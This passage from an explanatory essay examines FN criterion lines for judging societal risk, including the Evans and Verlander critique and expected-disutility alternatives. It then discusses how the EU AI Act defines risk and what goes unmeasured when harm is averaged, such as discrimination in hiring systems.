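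The correspondence fails for most sites, because they can have accidents of many sizes. A site on the British line whose accidents all kill the same number of people has 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a site's curve instead follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000, its expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over those values of N, just as expected excess loss is the area under a curve of harm probabilities. The total is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. If the worst accident kills 10,000, the total is about 0.098. Each tenfold increase in the worst accident adds roughly another 0.023, so a line with an exponent of 1 doesn't limit expected deaths unless something else limits the size of the worst accident.

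### A safer site that fails the test

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion FN‐lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The Dutch line can illustrate both objections.

Take a site whose only possible accident kills ten people, with a frequency of 0.000012 a year. The Dutch limit at ten deaths is 0.000010, so the site fails. Its expected deaths are 10 × 0.000012 = 0.00012 a year. A second site lies exactly on the line from ten deaths upwards, and it passes. Its expected deaths are

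10 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × (1/11² + 1/12² + …) ≈ 0.000195

or about 60% more than at the site that fails.

Extra weight on large accidents makes this result worse, though one might defend it by saying that the exponent of 2 deliberately gives them that weight, or that the second site's deaths are more spread out over different sizes of accident. If the second site's accidents stop at 1,000 deaths, its average of deaths squared is about 0.010 a year, more than eight times the first site's 0.0012. Someone who dislikes large accidents as much as the exponent suggests should therefore prefer the first site, which the line rejects.

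The inconsistency appears when a third source of danger is nearby. At site P, accidents that kill ten people are expected 9 times in a million years. At site Q, accidents that kill 100 are expected 5 times in 100 million years. An existing plant already adds accidents that kill 100, expected 6 times in 100 million years, and the authority applies the line to the whole area.

| New site | Highest share of the Dutch limit, site alone | Highest share with the existing plant |
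|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 91% |
| Q | 50% | 110% |

On its own, Q looks much safer than P. Beside the existing plant, P passes and Q fails, although the plant adds the same danger to both. The ranking reverses because only the point where the curve comes closest to the line affects the verdict. P and the plant come close to the line at different numbers of deaths, so neither makes the other look worse.

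Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst gives an accident with N deaths a disutility u(N), multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If u(N) is N, the total is expected deaths, while N² gives large accidents extra weight. The existing plant adds the same amount to P's total and Q's whatever the function, so it cannot change their order. Q has the lower total with both N and N².

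Minimising harm alone would mean closing every site, so in practice the rule has to weigh the disutility against a cost. To apply it, someone must also decide how much worse a disaster is than several small accidents with the same total number of deaths. The victims' families lose as much in either case, but a disaster may also overwhelm hospitals or empty a town. It seems better to count those effects as separate harms than to leave them implicit in an exponent.

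### What the lines do well

A criterion line sets a chance constraint for every size of accident. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises, so an operator can't satisfy the criterion by letting rare accidents become larger, which a single chance constraint would allow.

The test is a form of first-order stochastic dominance. If a site's curve never rises above the line, the site has no more expected disutility than an imaginary site lying exactly on the line, for every disutility function that rises with the number of deaths. (For the Dutch line, this covers only accidents that kill ten or more.) A site that passes is therefore at least as good as the standard, however one weighs large accidents. Evans and Verlander object to how the test treats sites that fail, because a site fails if even one such function ranks it below the imaginary site. For the site with ten-death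 accidents, that function counts accidents with ten or more deaths and ignores everything else about them. Few people hold that view, so the line is reasonable for screening sites but a poor basis for a final decision.

The Dutch line also blocks some exchanges that a limit on expected deaths would allow. A site that eliminates a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of ten deaths saves 0.0001 expected deaths a year. Under a limit on expected deaths, it could then add a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. The Dutch line limits the yearly chance of such an accident to 1 in a billion, so it would block the exchange. A steeper disutility function would also discourage the exchange, but authorities would first have to agree on one.

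Uncertain estimates give a regulator another reason to use a fixed test with a fixed method. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that different models of an accident's consequences can assign different levels of risk to the same type of plant. The Dutch responded by standardising the calculations, because they considered it more important for results to be comparable than to be correct in absolute terms. This helps authorities treat operators equally, but it is a stronger reason for standard models than for the line, since an authority could use the same standardised frequencies to calculate an expected disutility.

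### A legal definition without a formula

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't specify how to combine the two.

The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives expected excess loss. This would rank option A, with its frequent small losses, ahead of option B, with its rare large ones. A rule that adds a harm charge to a loss weight also combines probability and severity, but it ranks B ahead if the charge is large enough. Two assessors could therefore both follow the definition and reach opposite conclusions.

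The Act avoids part of the problem by listing many of the uses it treats as high-risk, such as certain hiring systems, so nobody has to calculate a score to classify them. The problem returns when the provider of such a system has to estimate its risks and judge whether those that remain are acceptable.

Beckers and colleagues start from this gap. They quote the draft of the law, which called for "taking into account both the severity of the possible harm and its probability", and note that people consulted on it had asked for a definition of harm. Their own measure, a shortfall from a default level of utility, gives an amount of harm that can be averaged. But they warn that averaging and adding up harm may still leave something out. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the victims all belong to one poor minority, and under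 the other they are a random selection. The share of people harmed and the average harm are the same, yet most people would judge the policies very differently. The same is true if one policy is certain to harm a named person and another gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

These examples matter for the AI Act because it covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. One automated hiring system might wrongly reject 1% of applicants at random, while another wrongly rejects the same number from a single ethnic group. Both could have the same figures for probability and severity, but only the second discriminates by ethnicity.
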